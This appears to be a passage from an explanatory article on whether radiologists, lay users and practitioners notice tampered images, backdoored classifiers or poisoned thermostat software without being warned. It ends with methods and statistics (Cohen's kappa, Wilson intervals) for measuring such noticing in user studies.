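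The researchers also gave the radiologists a questionnaire after each trial, because someone can misdiagnose a scan and still notice something odd about it. After the first trial, only one of the three reported anything abnormal, which was some noise near one of the removed cancers. Yet three-quarters of the scans were altered, and together the radiologists had made 180 readings of altered scans. They had spent about ten minutes on each scan, so haste is an unlikely explanation.

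Mirsky and colleagues suggested that the radiologists missed the alterations because of inattentional blindness, which means missing something obvious while busy with another task. But the alterations may just have been hard to see. Even after the warning, the radiologists suspected a removal more often at untouched sites (5 of 23) than at sites where there had been one (2 of 30).

The warning helped more with added cancers, and one radiologist recognised a pattern that revealed several of them as fake. The same radiologist also judged scans from a cruder attack, which pasted in nodules from other scans without fitting them to the surrounding tissue. With a warning, the radiologist caught all ten fakes but also called three of ten real cancers fake. None of these tests included a saliency map or neighbouring images, so they show how rarely people may notice tampering unaided, but they don't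 show whether an explanation would help.

### An open question about X-rays

The 2026 X-ray study had more readers, 17 radiologists from six countries. They rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave diagnoses, without knowing that ChatGPT had generated half of the images. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said that some images were AI-generated. After the researchers told them about the generated images, the radiologists correctly classified an average of 75% of the images as real or generated. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, gives a 95% interval of 68% to 81%.

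The 41% and 75% are not directly comparable, because the first is the share of radiologists who became suspicious and the second is the share of judgements that were correct. Each radiologist saw 77 generated images, and suspecting just one could be enough to be counted among the seven. The share of generated images that an unwarned radiologist noticed could therefore be far below 41%. The 75% also includes real images correctly judged to be real, and guessing would give 50%.

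Participants may also have lacked an explanation for anything odd they saw. *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) reports that 76% of them did not know that tools such as ChatGPT could produce realistic X-rays. The generated bones were often too smooth and the lungs too symmetrical, but someone who has never heard of generated X-rays might attribute this to image processing. Even when the radiologists knew about the fakes, their confidence was about the same for real and generated images, so it was not a useful guide.

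These X-rays were not adversarial examples, because nobody had made them to fool a classifier. But the study shows that some people can recognise fakes when asked an open question that doesn't mention them. Researchers should report asking such a question, because a participant who answers it has had more help than one who speaks up during routine work.

### Can an explanation reveal a fault that nobody suspects?

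Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations could alert people to a problem nobody had warned them about. They studied spurious cues, which are features that appear with a class in the training images but have no real connection to it. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children in one age group so that a classifier would learn to associate the tag with that age. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as cues. An attacker who plants a backdoor creates a similar association on purpose.

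The researchers counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed their label to the associated class more than 85% of the time. In a normal classifier, this had to happen less than 10% of the time.

In the user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend using it) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers randomly chose who would hear about possible spurious cues. Participants saw the classifier's predictions alone or with one of three explanations:

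- SmoothGrad, a gradient map averaged over several noisy copies of the image
- TCAV, a score for how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user has named in advance
- influence ranking, which shows the training images that most affected the result

| Median rating | Unwarned: normal | Unwarned: faulty | Warned: normal | Warned: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
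| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores gave faulty classifiers a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no explanation they tested was effective without a warning.

That conclusion depends on treating a rating of 3 as a failure to reject the classifier. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the faulty and normal classifiers the same median rating, while those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty one a point lower, which suggests that these explanations raised some doubt. People who saw influence ranking gave both a median of 3, so any doubt they had did not separate faulty classifiers from normal ones. But one-point differences in medians are rough evidence, since warned people who saw only predictions rated the faulty classifier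 above the normal one.

TCAV users also have to choose which concept to test. If they already suspect that a hospital tag affects the classifier, they can collect images with tags and measure the effect. Otherwise they will probably test anatomical features, and the researchers found that those scores did not reveal the problem.

Saliency maps have a similar limit, because they can highlight a tag only on an image that contains one. They can also highlight a tag that the classifier is not using. The researchers measured how closely maps of tagged dog pictures resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty classifiers, depending on the type of map, and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones. A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have little basis for deciding whether the classifier was faulty.

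*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some explanations. It tests whether faulty and normal classifiers produce different explanations when the cue is unknown. An explanation could not help without such a difference, but an unwarned person would still have to notice it and realise that it mattered.

### Attacks at home

People who do notice something wrong may blame the wrong cause. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* shows how easily this could happen outside a laboratory. For seven weeks in early 2023, 18 people in 10 households used a smart radiator valve whose software learned how warm they wanted a room at different energy prices. It predicted the target temperature with a simple formula:

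target temperature = preferred temperature if energy were free + price sensitivity × price

The software started with a preferred temperature of 22 °C and a price sensitivity of −0.245. At a price of 20, the target would be 22 − 0.245 × 20 = 17.1 °C. If an attacker made the software read the price as 30, the target would fall to about 14.7 °C. The study simulated attacks of this kind. It also simulated two attacks that added false training data, one through the ordinary controls and one with steps to hide the activity.

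A resident who found the room cold could blame a real price rise, a faulty valve or someone else in the household. Changes made through the ordinary controls would be especially easy to mistake for that person's changes. The participant who suspected an attack had noticed a real sign of it but wrongly dismissed the idea.

Participants made only limited use of the explanations, even though the model was simple enough to show in full. We can't infer from the study how often people would recognise attacks on image classifiers unprompted, but similar confusion is likely there. An inspector who sees a truck labelled "ostrich" may report a software bug, correctly noticing the error without recognising an attack.

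### Rare targets are easier to miss

Even people who know what to look for miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005, and psychologists call it the low-prevalence effect. In experiments reviewed in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), making targets rarer raised miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%.

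The effect also appears in clinical work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session. An article about the study, *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, gives the miss rates as 30% in normal screening and 12% in the session. The session also differed from daily work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

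Most of the research attributes the extra misses to a stricter criterion, not to a loss of sensitivity. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of clean images when half of the images are attacked. The reviewer's d′ is:

z(0.90) − z(0.10) = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56

If attacks become rare and the hit rate falls to 70% while d′ stays the same, the false-alarm rate must satisfy:

z(false-alarm rate) = 0.52 − 2.56 = −2.04

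That is a rate of about 2%. If the reviewer inspected all 10,000 images in the running example, missed attacks would rise from 10 to 30, but false alarms would fall from 990 to about 200. The reviewer would make far fewer mistakes in total, so the change is reasonable unless a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm.

Reviewers may also give up searching too soon or stop paying attention. In an experiment by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), 60 people searched for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time. The paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, links misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

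Attacks can be much rarer than that. In the running example, they make up only about 0.1% of the images that raise no alarm. In a game where people searched for illegal items, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

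Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only when they were told after each decision whether they were right. The feedback probably taught them how rare targets were. A reviewer who hears about every false alarm, but never about the attacks that got through, might also become reluctant to report attacks.

One possible remedy is to mix in short periods when targets are common and people receive feedback. In earlier experiments, this made people more willing to report targets, even after targets became rare again. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn. Planting known attacks among routine images would also warn reviewers, so the operator would no longer be relying on unprompted recognition.

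### Do practitioners have attacks in mind?

Participants in search experiments at least know what the target is. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why companies rarely defend their models against attacks. The interviewers first asked about people's backgrounds and projects without mentioning security, to see whether anyone would bring it up. They then asked about security in general, and after that asked what participants knew about attacks on machine learning before defining them.

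Almost none of the participants had tested a model against attacks before release, or considered doing so. None reported monitoring a model for attacks once it was in use. Several saw machine learning and security as completely separate fields, and it was often unclear who was responsible for defending a model. An employee who noticed a strange image might therefore not suspect an attack or know whom to tell.

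The researchers recruited participants through a freelancing website, and only a few worked with images, such as maintenance photographs or aerial pictures. The interviews reveal possible obstacles but not how common they are. The interviews also predate the recent spread of AI agents and AI-related security incidents, so awareness may have grown since.

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 people who used, managed or designed security tools, such as programs that detect malicious files. Few named resistance to adversarial attacks as a key factor in choosing a tool. Participants worried more about whether it classified things correctly, and described false alarms as an overwhelming problem. They think about attackers every day, but mostly about those who target the organisation rather than the detection program.

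The interviewees also had reservations about explanations. Highlighted features could help them check whether a tool was working properly, but they wanted context to help them decide what to do next, such as a link to earlier events. Some feared that explanations would overload or mislead analysts. The tools discussed in these interviews did not have to be image classifiers, so these preferences may not apply to saliency maps.

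Researchers have paid little attention to people's role in dealing with adversarial examples. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They filtered by title and abstract, so they could have missed user studies reported only in the body of a paper. They also point out that an attacker could wait until a model has been right several times, when people may have stopped checking it carefully.

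### How to count what people notice

To measure how often people notice an attack unprompted, researchers have to quantify participants' remarks without asking about attacks, since asking would alert them. Suppose ten practitioners each sort 40 images for an ordinary purpose, and one of the 40 is attacked. The researchers record what the practitioners say as they work.

Before the study starts, the researchers should decide what counts as an opportunity to notice. They might require the attacked image and the classifier's label to be on screen together for at least five seconds. Otherwise, they could later exclude participants who "didn't really look", which would make the noticing rate look higher. They should also choose a clean image of similar subject and difficulty for each participant as a comparison.

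Someone who doesn't know which images were attacked, or which participants saw an explanation, should then classify the remarks. Useful categories would be:

- no relevant remark
- the label is wrong
- something about the image looks strange
- someone may have tampered with the image

Keeping these apart prevents a bug report from being counted as recognition of an attack. It also preserves partial successes, such as the CT reader's comment about noise. Answers to a later question, such as "Did anything seem unusual?", should be counted separately.

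Two people should classify the remarks independently, since many will be ambiguous. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 40 remarks and each marks 10 as suspicion of tampering. They agree on 36 of the 40, or 90%. Marking 10 each at random, they would agree on average on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.73. For the interviews with security practitioners, Mink and colleagues aimed for a kappa of at least 0.8, and when they fell short, they discussed disagreements and revised their categories. The 90% agreement in this example would not meet that standard.

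The researchers should report suspicions about the clean images in the same way. If three of ten people suspect the attacked image and three of ten also suspect the clean one, the result is no evidence that people can tell the two apart.

A result of three out of ten is also very uncertain. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate, and works better for small samples than simply adding and subtracting a margin of error. With p as the observed share, n as the number of people and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is:

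[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.3 and n = 10, this becomes:

(0.300 + 0.192 ± 1.96 × √(0.0210 + 0.0096)) / 1.384 = (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384

The interval runs from about 11% to 60%. If six of ten people in another group noticed the attack with a saliency map, their interval would be about 31% to 83%. These ranges overlap widely, so even doubling the observed rate would be weak evidence that the map had helped. If nobody in a group of ten noticed, the true rate could still be as high as 28%.

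The same calculation gives about 22% to 64% for the seven of 17 radiologists who mentioned AI-generated X-rays, and 6% to 79% for the one of three who noticed something odd in a CT scan. Using all 180 readings of altered CT scans would give a narrower range, from 0.1% to 3.1%, but it would treat each radiologist's 60 readings as if they came from 60 different people. A radiologist who doesn't suspect tampering on the first scan probably won't on the next.
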